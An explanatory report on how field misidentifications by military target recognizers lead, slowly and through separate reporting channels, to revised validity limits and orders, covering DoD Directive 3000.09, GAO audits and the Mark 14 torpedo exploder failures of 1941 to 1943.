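# How Misidentifications in Combat Change the Stated Limits of Target Recognizers

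## Validity limits and the path from a field error to a changed order

A target recognizer is a device or program that sorts what a sensor detects into classes such as tank, truck or missile launcher, or into friend, enemy and unknown. Armed forces connect recognizers to radars, cameras, thermal imagers and sonars. One long-serving kind, identification friend or foe (IFF), sends a coded radio question that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Patriot air-defence system sorts the aircraft it tracks into categories that include "true friend", "unknown" and "hostile". Engineers wrote the rules for these older machines. A learned recognizer gets its rules from training, in which developers feed a program thousands of labelled pictures and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels.

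A misidentification is a wrong class or identity given to a real object, whether or not anyone fires. It can lead a crew to shoot at an allied aircraft or a civilian truck, or to let a real threat pass. Armed forces therefore test a recognizer before they issue it and document the conditions under which they trust it. Combat sometimes shows that these conditions are wrong, and correcting them depends on whether news of the error reaches the engineers, the people who maintain the document and the officers who write the orders.

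Evidence on how a field error leads to a changed order comes from reporting rules and audits, wartime archives, friendly-fire inquiries, records of strikes on civilians, accounts of combat data and laboratory experiments. Armed forces keep much of the record secret. For example, *FM 44 85 Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, a U.S. Army manual posted online in 2016, refers readers to a separate secret manual for Patriot's classified capabilities. Most documented cases concern rule-based recognizers, or crews who identified a target with a machine's help, so there is less evidence on learned recognizers.

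### Why the error rate depends on conditions

In an invented example, an army flies a camera drone over desert roads. A learned recognizer labels each vehicle "truck" or "launcher", and a ground crew sees the label and decides whether to fire. Engineers tested the recognizer in clear desert air, where it correctly labeled 95% of launchers and mislabeled 1% of trucks as launchers. When the dusty season starts, it begins labeling civilian trucks carrying water and pipes as launchers.

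*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, divides recognition into two stages. Detection finds the places in an image where a target may be, and classification gives each a class. Dust can impair both stages, because it lowers the contrast between vehicle and road, so detection misses some vehicles, and blurs the outlines that distinguish a launch tube from a load of pipes.

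Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, added artificial fog at ten densities to clear-weather video of drones and ran the same detector on every version. Its accuracy score fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest fog, and most of the loss came in light to moderate fog. A test with only two settings, clear and foggy, would miss the narrow range where reliability drops most. The ten densities cannot be converted into metres of visibility for a manual, because the simple formula that generated the fog did not use real distances. In *Quantifying System-Level Performance Bottlenecks in Hyperspectral Target Detection* (2026), the clarity of the air was also among the four strongest influences on detection by cameras that record many narrow colour bands.

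The ground behind a vehicle can affect recognition as much as the air in front of it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in two simple landscapes. It identified the correct type in 96.8% of unseen images from those landscapes, but in only 22.8% of images from three new, more cluttered ones. A network given only the background, with the vehicle blanked out, scored 75.6% in the familiar landscapes and 6.9% in the new ones. Much of the apparent skill at recognizing vehicles came from recognizing places. The invented recognizer could have the same flaw. If most launchers in its training images stood on pale sand and most trucks on dark asphalt, dust on the asphalt would make it more likely to classify trucks as launchers.

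A recognizer can mistake an unfamiliar target for a familiar one. Shaya also trained networks on 30 vehicle types seen at the test angle and ten types seen only at an angle 45 degrees away. In the test, the networks labeled 89.5% of the images of those ten types as one of the other 30, and nothing in the output marked these vehicles as unknown. A recognizer could likewise label a new model of water tanker on the desert road as a launcher.

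Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, found that their best detector missed more than 40% of drones. Misses were more common for very small targets, against cluttered urban backgrounds and during thermal crossover, the times of day when an object and its surroundings are at nearly the same temperature. They also warn that the detector receives different input if images are processed differently in use than in training, for example by mapping temperature to colour in another way. So a software update to the camera can change a recognizer's error rate even if the recognizer itself stays the same.

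An enemy deliberately changes the conditions in which a recognizer operates. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the American directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lists decoys, jamming and spoofing (false signals) among the causes of failure, alongside human error and faulty code.

Even with all of this held constant, the proportion of wrong labels depends on the mix of vehicles on the road. On a test range with 500 launchers and 500 trucks, the invented recognizer's clear-air rates give 475 correct launcher labels and 5 wrong ones. On a road with 20 launchers among 2,000 vehicles, the same rates give 19 correct labels and about 20 wrong ones, so about half the launcher labels are on trucks. If dust cuts the launchers found to 80 in 100 and raises the trucks mislabelled to 8 in 100, the same road produces 16 correct labels and about 158 wrong ones.

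### From a written limit to a permission

A validity limit is a written statement of the conditions under which users can rely on a recognizer's tested performance. For the invented recognizer it might read, "Launcher label valid by day, visibility 5 km or more, range up to 3 km, software version 2.1." Real ones take several forms. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a U.S. Navy specification for combat-system manuals, requires a manual to give tracking accuracy in clear and in degraded environments, describe the merits of each source of identification, tabulate how long each typically takes, and summarize the system's "capabilities and limitations". Learned recognizers come with a model card, a short document that gives a trained model's intended uses, measured performance under various conditions, and limitations. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of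 AI-enabled systems, requires model cards in a programme's test strategy. Developers of self-driving cars call the validity limit an "operational design domain". The tests in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) help to find its boundary by exposing a simulated car's vision to increasingly harsh conditions until it fails.

A stated limit reflects the range of conditions that testers covered. Nobody had flown the hypothetical recognizer in dust when the army issued it, so its performance there was unknown. It could have been nearly as good as in clear air, or useless.

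An order uses the limit to set what crews may do. The brigade's staff might write: "When visibility is 5 km or more, crews may request a strike on a launcher label. Otherwise they need a second source." The limit describes how often the label is right, and the order adds the commander's judgement of how many mistakes are tolerable, which no test can supply. American commanders have a formal duty to keep their orders consistent with the limits, because the directive requires them to use such weapons "in a manner consistent with their design, testing, certification" and training. The duty covers semi-autonomous systems, including those that only point out possible targets for an operator to choose, as in the example. The directive's wording may change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that a 2026 White House memorandum told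 the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

When the staff write the order, they leave out the range and the software version, and a tired crew may remember only that launcher labels are good enough to shoot on.

### The return path

A correction has to go the other way, starting with someone noticing the error. A crew may zoom in on a "launcher" and see a water tanker. If the crew has already fired, the error can be found only through battle damage assessment, the check after a strike of what the weapon hit and with what effect. The follow-up rate is the share of engagements whose true target someone later establishes. If the brigade strikes ten vehicles in dust and follows up two, the other eight stay in its log as launchers, even if they were something else. The opposite error, a launcher labelled as a truck, is even harder to discover because nobody fires on the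 vehicle or checks it afterwards.

The crew then has to report what it saw. A deficiency report is a formal notice from users to the responsible engineers that equipment does not perform as it should, with a set form and deadlines for handling it. A lessons-learned system is the set of offices and databases that collect, check and circulate observations from operations, mostly to other units and trainers. Corrections to the manual follow a separate route. The U.S. Army, for example, asks readers of the Patriot manual to send comments on a separate form to the Air Defense Artillery School. A crew that picks the wrong route may warn other units without ever reaching the engineers. An engineer also learns little from a report such as "Bad label, dust" without the time, range, visibility, software version and recording.

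Next, someone assigns the cause to the recognizer, the data, the equipment or the crew. In the example, the recognizer's threshold for the launcher label may be too low, the training pictures may contain no dust, dust may have coated the lens, or the crew may have fired at a visibility of 2 km, outside the written limit. The last explanation is the easiest to prove and to act on. An investigator who stops there will recommend more training for crews, the limit will stay as it was, and nobody will learn how the recognizer behaves in dust. Learned recognizers also make it harder to separate a fault in the recognizer from a fault in the data. An engineer can often find the bad rule in a rule-based machine, but a network trained without pictures of dust contains no single faulty line of code.

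To test a suspected cause, engineers replay the recording through the same software version and see whether the wrong label returns. They need the image the recognizer received. Lenhard and colleagues describe how thermal cameras compress their raw signal into a coarser image for display and storage, a step that engineers generally cannot undo without the camera's settings. A saved video may therefore fail to reproduce a real error. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that a Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would strengthen record-keeping by requiring autonomous weapons to record target-selection data and logic, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Once the error reappears, engineers can vary one thing at a time, for instance by adding artificial dust to clear footage or blanking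 out the truck to see whether the road alone produces the launcher label.

Someone with authority now chooses to repair the recognizer, narrow its limit or do nothing. A repair makes it work in dust. Narrowing the limit leaves the recognizer unchanged but removes dust from the list of conditions in which crews may rely on it.

Repairing a recognizer preserves the capability, but it can shift errors elsewhere. When Levy Birkental and colleagues retrained their detector on a mixture of clear and foggy images, it did better at every fog density but lost 9.1% of its accuracy in clear air and still collapsed in the thickest fog. Retraining is also less predictable than editing a rule. The Department of Defense testing manual notes that several training runs on the same data can yield different models. A repaired recognizer therefore needs new tests in clear air as well as in dust.

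Narrowing the stated limits is easy by comparison. Shaya suggests handing an image to a human analyst whenever its viewing angle is far from any in the reference library, which requires only information the system already has, not a better network. But narrower limits can put the unit at a disadvantage. If the brigade may not use launcher labels in dust, the enemy can move launchers in dust. Sometimes no change is needed, because one mislabelled truck may be chance or because the written limit already excluded the conditions in which the error occurred. How many reports justify a change is a statistical question.

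The decision has no effect until it reaches the people at the screens. The engineers publish a new manual page, model card or software version. Staffs find and rewrite every order that contains the old figure, including those of allied units. An old order can remain in force for weeks after the engineers correct the manual. Commanders brief both the day and night crews.

### Time to restriction and time to revision

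A commander can issue a restriction, a quick order that narrows how a unit may use a weapon, before any of this is complete and before anyone fully understands the fault. Time to restriction is the interval from the first field failure to that order. Time to revision is the interval from the first field failure to a corrected published limit or a tested repair. Both intervals include any time before anyone noticed the failure.

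Suppose the recognizer first labels a truck as a launcher on day 0. On day 9 a crew sees the mistake, and on day 10 the brigade commander forbids strikes in dust based on a launcher label alone. Time to restriction is 10 days. The engineers receive usable recordings on day 30 and reproduce the error on day 75, and a retrained version passes its tests on day 160. Time to revision is 160 days, even if the new manual page and the last rewritten order arrive a month later.

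The commander needed only a suspicion and the authority to issue an order, and can withdraw it next week if the suspicion proves wrong. The engineers need recordings, new pictures taken in dust, a cause they can demonstrate, test time and the agreement of several organizations. The Department of Defense directive calls for retesting when a system changes after its initial operational tests. For autonomous weapons within the directive's senior-review process, senior officials must review the weapon again if its algorithm or operating environment changes beyond what they earlier approved.

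Some rules, however, are meant to make faults easier to correct. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Under the Department of Defense manual, test organizations also support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version helps when an update caused the fault, but it would not help the desert recognizer, because no earlier version had been exposed to dust either.

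A quick restriction can also slow the revision of the published limit. Once crews stop relying on launcher labels in dust, fewer recordings of the error reach the engineers, and there is less pressure to fix it. If the commander's successor then lets the order lapse, the old published limit is still in place.

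## The reporting rules and what audits found

The American armed forces have a formal channel for nearly every step between a misidentification in combat and a change to a recognizer's published limits. Units can report bad equipment, readers can propose corrections to a manual, and the commands that maintain weapons can restrict a whole fleet with one message. Each channel has its own paperwork and responsible office. A crew whose recognizer labels water tankers as launchers has to choose among these channels, and its choice largely determines whether the published limit can change.

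### Reports to the engineers

Air Force deficiency reports follow Technical Order 00-35D-54, *USAF Deficiency Reporting, Investigation, and Resolution*. Technical orders are the service's binding equipment manuals, and this one still governs all Air Force organizations, according to *Deficiency Reporting* (2026), the local instruction at Edwards Air Force Base, a major flight-test base. Edwards issued that instruction in July 2026 to replace a version from February 2013, so its testers worked for 13 years under local rules that predated most learned recognizers.

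Reporters sort deficiencies into two categories. Category I covers faults that could kill or severely injure someone, destroy major equipment or directly restrict combat readiness, and Category II covers the rest. Navy aviation uses the same split. *Sample Category I Quality Deficiency Report*, a page from an undated Navy training manual, gives units two working days after discovering a fault to send a Category I report by message, and five for a Category II report. These deadlines may have changed since. Category II reports go on Standard Form 368 to the field office responsible for the item's engineering. Faults that could cause death, injury or the loss of an aircraft also require a hazardous material report, which units should send within 24 hours according to *Quality deficiency report*, from the same kind of manual.

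All these deadlines run from discovery, so an error that nobody notices has no deadline. In the desert example, the recognizer first mislabelled a truck on day 0 and a crew noticed on day 9. Under the Navy's rules, a hazard report would be due on day 10, a Category I report by day 13 at the latest if a weekend intervened, and a Category II report by day 16. The crew could meet every deadline and still report the fault more than two weeks after it began. The deadlines cover only the filing, and the investigation and repair come afterwards.

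Standard Form 368, the Product Quality Deficiency Report, is better suited to reporting a broken part than a wrong label. It has boxes for the manufacturer, the part and serial numbers, the date of manufacture and the hours of operation at failure. A unit that finds a cracked bracket can fill these in and hold the bracket for inspection. When the recognizer mislabels a truck, there is no broken part to hold, and every copy of the software would probably make the same mistake. The form has no boxes for the facts an engineer needs (range, visibility, software version and the recording), so the crew has to remember to include them in the free-text description.

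Choosing a category is also harder when the fault is in a recognizer. A crew that sees the water tanker in time and holds fire suffers no harm, so it could reasonably file under Category II, or blame the label on dust and file nothing. A crew that fired on the same label would have a Category I fault. The recognizer made the same mistake in both cases, and the engineers would learn as much from either recording.

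### Corrections, warnings and lessons

Army readers propose corrections to a manual on DA Form 2028, and Air Force readers use AF Form 847. Anyone can submit a form at any time, and the office that owns the publication decides whether to make the change. This is the most direct way to change a printed limit, but a crew can usually show only that the old figure is wrong. To replace "visibility 5 km or more" with a better number, the office needs test results, which the engineers and testers have.

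Navy aviation has a stricter rule for dangerous errors in technical manuals. A unit must report an error within 24 hours if it could lead to death, injury or damage. The report goes at the same time to the office that handles technical publications and the engineering office responsible for the equipment, while ordinary correction forms are not guaranteed to reach both. Wrong measurement values count as errors, so a visibility limit that is too generous would arguably qualify.

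The Army's materiel commands, which buy and maintain its equipment, send units urgent warnings as safety-of-use messages for ground equipment and safety-of-flight messages for aircraft. A message can order every unit at once to stop using an item, inspect it or operate it within narrower conditions. A crew can only report a fault, and the materiel command decides whether it is serious enough for a message. The Air Force makes similar changes through safety supplements to its technical orders, which override the printed text until the next regular revision.

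Air Force weapons and tactics specialists write tactics bulletins to tell crews about a new threat or a workaround faster than they could revise a full tactics manual. A bulletin might tell crews to check every launcher label with a second sensor in dust. That could prevent a wrong strike within days, but it would not change the recognizer or its stated limit.

The Joint Lessons Learned Program covers doctrine, organization, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, facilities and policy across all the services. A recognizer fault could therefore be recorded as a materiel problem for the engineers or as a training problem for the crews. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Lessons Learned Program* lists the program's five phases as discovery, validation, resolution, evaluation and dissemination. Staff collect an observation, check it, assign someone to fix the problem, see whether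 the fix worked and spread the result. They cannot rewrite a weapon's software or manual, so the resolution phase depends on the office that can.

| Channel | Who files or issues | Deadline | Who decides | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency report (Standard Form 368 or message) | Unit that finds the fault | Navy aviation: 2 working days for Category I, 5 for Category II | Engineering office responsible for the item | Hardware or software, and through the engineers the published limit |
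| Hazardous material report (Navy aviation) | Unit that finds the fault | 24 hours | Engineering and safety offices | Can prompt a restriction or repair |
| Manual correction (DA Form 2028, AF Form 847) | Any user | None | Office that owns the publication | Manual, including a printed limit |
| Dangerous manual error (Navy aviation) | Unit that finds the error | 24 hours | Publications and engineering offices | Manual |
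| Safety-of-use message (Army) | Materiel command | Units comply by the date in the message | Materiel command | Permitted use, across the force |
| Tactics bulletin | Tactics specialists | None | Tactics specialists and their command | Advice to crews |
| Joint Lessons Learned Program | Units and staffs | None for a single observation | Office assigned to resolve the issue | Nothing directly |

The brigade's order is missing from the table because none of these channels leads to it. Suppose the desert crew sends only a deficiency report, even a perfect one, and the engineers confirm the fault and change the model card. The school that owns the crew manual has received no correction form, so it leaves the old sentence in place. The brigade staff wrote its order from the manual and has no reason to revisit it. If the crew sends only a correction form, the school may narrow the sentence in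 the manual, but the engineers go on developing the recognizer without any dusty images. Separate offices own the report, the manual and the order, so a correction is complete only when someone takes it to all three.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, adds duties beyond these channels. After a weapon's initial operational test, a trial with ordinary troops under realistic conditions, the Department of Defense must collect the data on the system that its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation requires. The retesting required after a later change must show that critical safety features still work as well as before. Testers use simulation and other automated tools where they can.

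They also look for new operating states. An operating state is a variable, or set of variables, that describes the system's status. If the engineers gave the desert recognizer a dust mode, in which it required more evidence before labelling anything a launcher, the mode would be a new operating state and testers would have to examine it separately. The recognizer would also need rules for switching in and out of the mode, and a change to such rules may require a new operational test of the entire weapon.

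Retraining on dusty images is harder to fit into this scheme. It could change the label on any vehicle without adding a mode or a switch, so a tester looking for new states might find none. The directive partly covers this with a separate rule for AI, requiring testers to check that the AI is robust according to its design requirements. How much testing a retrained recognizer receives then depends on those requirements. If they omit dust, the recognizer could meet all of them and still fail on the road.

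The directive does not require anyone to revise a validity limit after a field error, though several provisions come close. The services must monitor for changes in a system's design or operating environment that call for more testing. They must also periodically review training, tactics and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand a system's capabilities and limitations under realistic conditions. For weapons that need senior approval, officials must confirm before fielding that someone is watching for changes in data inputs and use. But the directive does not define "periodically", and the monitoring duty covers only changes in the system or its surroundings. When a recognizer that was always poor in dust is first used in dust, an official could argue either that nothing has changed or that the dusty season is a new environment compared with the test range. Both readings are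 defensible, and the directive sets no deadline for choosing between them.

The directive's definitions also make some errors more visible than others. A "failure" includes an "actual or perceived" loss of function, so a crew's suspicion is enough to qualify. But the directive's main purpose is to prevent unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. When a crew catches a wrong label in time, no force is used, so monitoring focused mainly on unintended engagements would miss the error, even though such near misses are likely to be the most plentiful evidence about the recognizer.

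The rules are weaker for the kinds of recognizer with the longest combat record. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, do not need special approval from three senior officials. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack are also exempt when they are meant to engage materiel such as missiles and aircraft. An air-defence battery in automatic mode could fall into this group. Exempt weapons still need testing after a change, but a new algorithm does not require the officials' approval. For weapons that do need approval, the officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive it, but not the testing rules, in cases of urgent military need. Such requests are most likely in war, when most field errors also occur.

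The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. If the drone in the desert example carried no weapon and its crew passed each label to a distant artillery unit, lawyers could disagree about whether the directive covered the recognizer. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. Under that definition, the labelling software would have to meet the same testing requirements as the missile.

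### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Much of the follow-up after fielding depends on the Pentagon's operational test office. Its director sets the standards for collecting data on fielded systems and decides when a new operating state needs more tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from about 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive) and end its contractor support, arguing that it did redundant work. The services must still monitor what they field, but the cut left far fewer people outside the services to set standards for that monitoring or insist on a new test.

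National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in early September, and public sources show no new version as of early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the public baseline. The memorandum also orders a yearly review, which is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to the CSIS analysis. Officials could use these reviews to act on field errors, but their stated purpose is to keep pace with what AI systems can do.

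The memorandum also reverses several oversight requirements from the Biden administration, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the memorandum calls for standard methods for testing and evaluating high-security AI systems, and predicted that the new directive might relax its demands for less risky kinds of autonomy. Common test methods would help engineers compare a recognizer before and after a repair, but would not by themselves alert them to a field error.

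A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, warning that an update that weakened safeguards or compressed testing would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. He added that such an incident could lead a host country to withdraw American basing or overflight rights, and that this gives adversaries a reason to provoke one by deceiving a hastily fielded system. By that reasoning, a foreign government could impose a restriction before any American commander did. Gallego asked the Pentagon six questions, on subjects such as preventing friendly fire, briefing allies and staffing for civilian-harm work, but none specifically about how an error in the field would lead to new tests or a narrower limit.

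Congress may fill part of that gap with the repository proposed in the Senate committee's draft defence bill, which Liang described. Someone would still have to connect an entry in the repository to a page in a manual.

British military aviation links limits to accountability more closely than the American directive does. The Release to Service sets the conditions within which crews may operate a type of aircraft and its equipment, and senior officers known as duty holders are personally accountable for the risk to life from flying it. The Ministry of Defence introduced that role after Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and, in 2009, criticized the ministry for diluting responsibility for airworthiness. The American directive divides the work more widely. Research officials set standards for developmental testing, the test office oversees operational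 tests, the services write tactics and training, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs publishes joint doctrine, and regional commanders use the weapons. The British arrangement makes it clearer who must act on a known danger, but it was designed for aircraft safety and still depends on crews to notice and report wrong labels.

### Audits of lessons learned and combat identification

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the services' lessons-learned systems in a 1995 report on military training, *Potential to Use Lessons Learned to Avoid Past Mistakes Is Largely Untapped*. The services had run these systems for years, but GAO found that units were repeating many of the same mistakes in major exercises and operations, including some that could cause friendly fire or make bombs and missiles miss. GAO blamed weak analysis of recurring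 problems and weak follow-up, so the services could not be sure that reported problems had been solved. In terms of the five phases, the services were better at discovery than at resolution and evaluation.

In 2001 GAO returned to a closely related problem in *Combat Identification Systems*, a report on the equipment and procedures that forces use to tell friend from enemy. Friendly fire had caused about 24% of American deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. The auditors found that a decade later the Pentagon still needed a firmer plan to link the services' separate projects and a management structure strong enough to carry it out. They recommended adequate funding, a management framework updated every year, and an "enterprise architecture", a detailed blueprint of the tasks, equipment, connections and technical standards involved.

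GAO lists all three recommendations as closed and implemented. The Air Force provided $10 million for the part of the blueprint that covered air operations, and the Pentagon provided another $1.2 million for the rest. They finished the blueprint at the end of 2003, about nine months after the invasion of Iraq began in March, and used it to identify gaps for the 2005 budget.

In his master's thesis at the Marine Corps staff college, *Air-to-Ground Fratricide Reduction Technology* (2005), Air Force major Sean Larkin found that between 1991 and 2003 the Pentagon had moderately improved the systems that show crews where friendly units are, but had fielded no major new technology for identifying targets. American forces therefore entered Afghanistan and Iraq with essentially the same tools they had in 1991 for preventing air-to-ground fratricide, the military term for killing one's own side.

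The equipment Larkin described had well-known limits. Crews often could not see the identification panels on friendly vehicles from the distance at which they needed to decide. Infrared strobe lights worked better at night but depended on clear weather. In Iraq, coalition ground forces used up to nine systems to track their own vehicles. Not every vehicle carried one, and the network was too slow to locate moving vehicles accurately. The radio tags and other devices then under evaluation sorted vehicles only into "friendly" and "unknown", so a crew would still have to decide by other means whether an unknown vehicle was hostile. The evaluation was due to end with an assessment of military usefulness in late 2005, more than 14 years after the Gulf War.

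Missing reports cannot explain that delay, because the Gulf War had exposed the weakness publicly and the Pentagon had pursued several technical remedies. Larkin concluded that better tactics and rules of engagement could not reduce friendly fire below its existing level without better equipment. His evidence was that the pattern had persisted over three wars, but other factors, such as faster ground advances and closer air support, might also explain it. He also noted that friendly fire accounted for 17% of American casualties, killed and wounded, in 1991, roughly the same share as in earlier wars. That share alone does not show whether identification had become better or worse.

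In 2001, GAO recommended a management framework that officials would update every year. The Pentagon gave U.S. Joint Forces Command oversight of combat identification requirements and of the blueprint, but closed the command in 2011. Marking the recommendation as implemented could not guarantee that a later office would keep updating the framework.

Open deficiencies are another measure of how quickly reports lead to repairs. The Pentagon's test office counted 873 unresolved deficiencies in the F-35 fighter in its 2019 annual report and 871 in its 2020 report. Engineers fixed faults during that year, but new ones were reported almost as fast. The number in Category I fell from 13 to 10. Even a report that is filed on time, accepted and correctly categorized can wait behind hundreds of others. These figures cover every kind of fault in the aircraft, and few of them may be recognition errors.

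None of these counts traces a single recognizer fault from the first wrong label to a corrected manual and a rewritten order. GAO evaluated management and closed its recommendations when the responsible offices produced the plans and funding it had called for. It did not measure how often crews misidentified vehicles before and after those changes. A tally of deficiency reports shows the size of a backlog but not how long each fault went undiscovered before anyone filed. The deadlines in the rules don't show when units actually report, since a unit may file late or not at all. DefenseScoop noted that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 or which weapons have gone through the directive's reviews, so outsiders cannot check whether a field error has ever led to a new review.

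Other official records are created in response to harm. Investigators study friendly-fire deaths largely to establish what happened and who was responsible, and separate rules govern how civilian harm is assessed. Tracing one technical fault through every office requires comparing the complaints, test results and orders, which armed forces usually release only decades later.

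## The American magnetic torpedo exploder, 1941 to 1943

The U.S. Navy's records on its submarine torpedo failures after Pearl Harbor are now open, some only since December 1996, so historians can date most steps from the first failure to the last repair. The Mark 14 was the Navy's newest submarine torpedo when the war began. Its warhead carried a 91-pound Mark 6 exploder with two triggers. The contact trigger fired when the torpedo struck a hull, and the magnetic trigger fired when the exploder sensed a ship's magnetic field, so that the warhead would explode beneath the keel, where warships had no armour.

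The magnetic trigger was a simple recognizer. It classified the signal from its coils as "ship" or "no ship" by a rule built into its wiring, and nobody could check the result before the warhead exploded. An explosion in open water short of the target was a false positive, like labeling a truck as a launcher, and a failure to explode under a ship was a miss, like failing to recognize a launcher.

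### How the exploder sensed a ship

A steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field around it. As a torpedo ran through the distorted region, the changing field produced a voltage in the exploder's coils. When the amplified voltage was high enough, an electronic switch released a stored charge into an electromagnet, which tripped the same mechanism as a collision would. The coil voltage was V = k · v · (dB/dx), where v is the torpedo's speed, dB/dx is the change in the horizontal part of the field per yard travelled, and k is a constant for the coils. Any fast enough change in the horizontal field could therefore trigger the exploder, whether or not a ship caused it.

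That rule worked only in some parts of the world. The earth's field is level at the magnetic equator and vertical at the magnetic poles. According to a history of American torpedoes from the Naval Submarine League, the horizontal part of the field changes most sharply where the field is steep, and the change peaks almost directly under the keel. Where the field is nearly level, the change is gentler and peaks elsewhere, so the same circuit can fire early or fail to fire. The field dipped at about 60 degrees at the Naval Torpedo Station in Newport, Rhode Island, where engineers developed the exploder. American submarines fought their first battles off the Philippines and Indochina, close to the magnetic equator. A correct validity limit would have restricted the magnetic trigger to waters with a steep field, but the Navy had set no such limit when it entered the war.

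### Two live shots before the war

Newport began the project in 1922 and tested the exploder in May 1926 by firing torpedoes at the hulk of an old submarine. According to The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective*, one torpedo ran under the target without exploding and another sank it. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the wartime history of the Bureau of Ordnance, the Washington office responsible for naval weapons, mentions only the success. Newport did not test the exploder with a live warhead against a ship again before the war. One success in two shots is compatible with almost any true success rate from 1% to 99%.

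Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, describes a secret Navy test at the equator in the early 1930s that tried to measure the magnetic field of the cruiser *Indianapolis*, but he concludes that the Bureau still did not grasp how much the field varied from place to place. Most testing took place at one magnetic latitude. Practice torpedoes carried dummy heads and were designed to run under their targets, because each torpedo cost about $10,000 and the Navy did not want to destroy them.

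Secrecy also kept the exploder from its users. Until the summer of 1941 the fleet trained with the Mark 5, which looked identical but had no magnetic trigger. In 1939 the Newport station reported unexplained early explosions. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and warned that the station's engineers were not testing the exploder properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate.

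### From the first failure to Nimitz's order

On 14 December 1941 the submarine *Sargo* fired a torpedo off Indochina that exploded 18 seconds after leaving the tube, according to Weapons and Warfare. At its high-speed setting of 46 knots, a Mark 14 covers about 466 yards in 18 seconds, and the exploder armed after about 450, so the warhead apparently went off almost as soon as it could. On the same day, according to WW2DB's *14 Dec 1941*, torpedoes from the submarine *Seawolf* ran too deep off Luzon.

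*Sargo*'s captain, Tyrell Jacobs, had his crew switch off the magnetic trigger during that patrol and got into considerable trouble for it. Cox (2017) recounts in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four ships on 24 December without a hit. Matthews reports that submarines fired at least 96 torpedoes in 45 attacks in the first weeks of fighting around Luzon and sank three ships.

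In late January 1942 the Bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor. A submarine staff officer recalled that its torpedo expert found no fault in the crews' procedures, yet his report blamed the crews for everything. The Bureau already had results from Newport's October 1941 tests suggesting that the Mark 14 ran four feet deeper than its setting, but nobody had told the submarine commands. After more tests, the Bureau passed on the four-foot figure in a letter of 30 March 1942 and told the whole submarine force on 29 April.

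In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in Western Australia, had a crew fire torpedoes through a fishing net to measure how deep they ran. His men filled a practice head with a solution that matched the weight of a real warhead. According to HistoryNet, a torpedo set for 10 feet cut the net at 25, and two more ran 8 and 11 feet too deep, an average error of about 11 feet. The Bureau of Ordnance objected that Lockwood's men had balanced the torpedoes wrongly, so he repeated the test and got the same result. After Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened, the Bureau acknowledged a 10-foot error on 1 August.

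Once torpedoes ran at the right depth, far more of them exploded early. Submariners estimated that this happened on about 10% of shots, while the Bureau, working from combat reports, estimated no more than 2%. Defense Media Network's *Rear Adm. Charles Lockwood, the problems with the Mark 14* reports that Pacific submarines fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942, so the two estimates would mean about 144 early explosions in a year or fewer than 30. The Bureau blamed badly adjusted generator parts and proposed arming the exploder after 700 yards instead of 450. The Pacific commands rejected the longer distance and asked for a simpler exploder.

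On 9 April 1943 the submarine *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven exploded early, and the attack only lightly damaged one carrier. Lockwood, by then commanding the Pacific Fleet's submarines, combined his captains' reports with decoded Japanese messages that described early explosions, and took this evidence to Admiral Chester Nimitz, the fleet's commander. On 24 June 1943 Nimitz ordered crews to disable the magnetic trigger. *Torpedoes* gives the date as 24 July, probably a slip, since Cox, the Naval Submarine League history and *The Submarine Review* all give June.

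Nimitz's order did not bind the submarines based in Australia, where Rear Admiral Ralph Christie had succeeded Lockwood. Christie kept the magnetic exploder in use until December 1943 according to the Naval Submarine League history, or until the spring of 1944 according to *Torpedoes*.

| Fault | First field failure | Order or notice limiting use | Time to restriction | Corrected limit or repair | Time to revision |
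|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 14 December 1941 | 29 April 1942, with too small a correction | 136 days | 1 August 1942 | 230 days |
| Magnetic trigger, Pacific Fleet | 14 December 1941 | 24 June 1943 | 557 days | March 1945 | About 39 months |
| Magnetic trigger, Australian command | 14 December 1941 | December 1943 or spring 1944 | 24 to 28 months | March 1945 | About 39 months |
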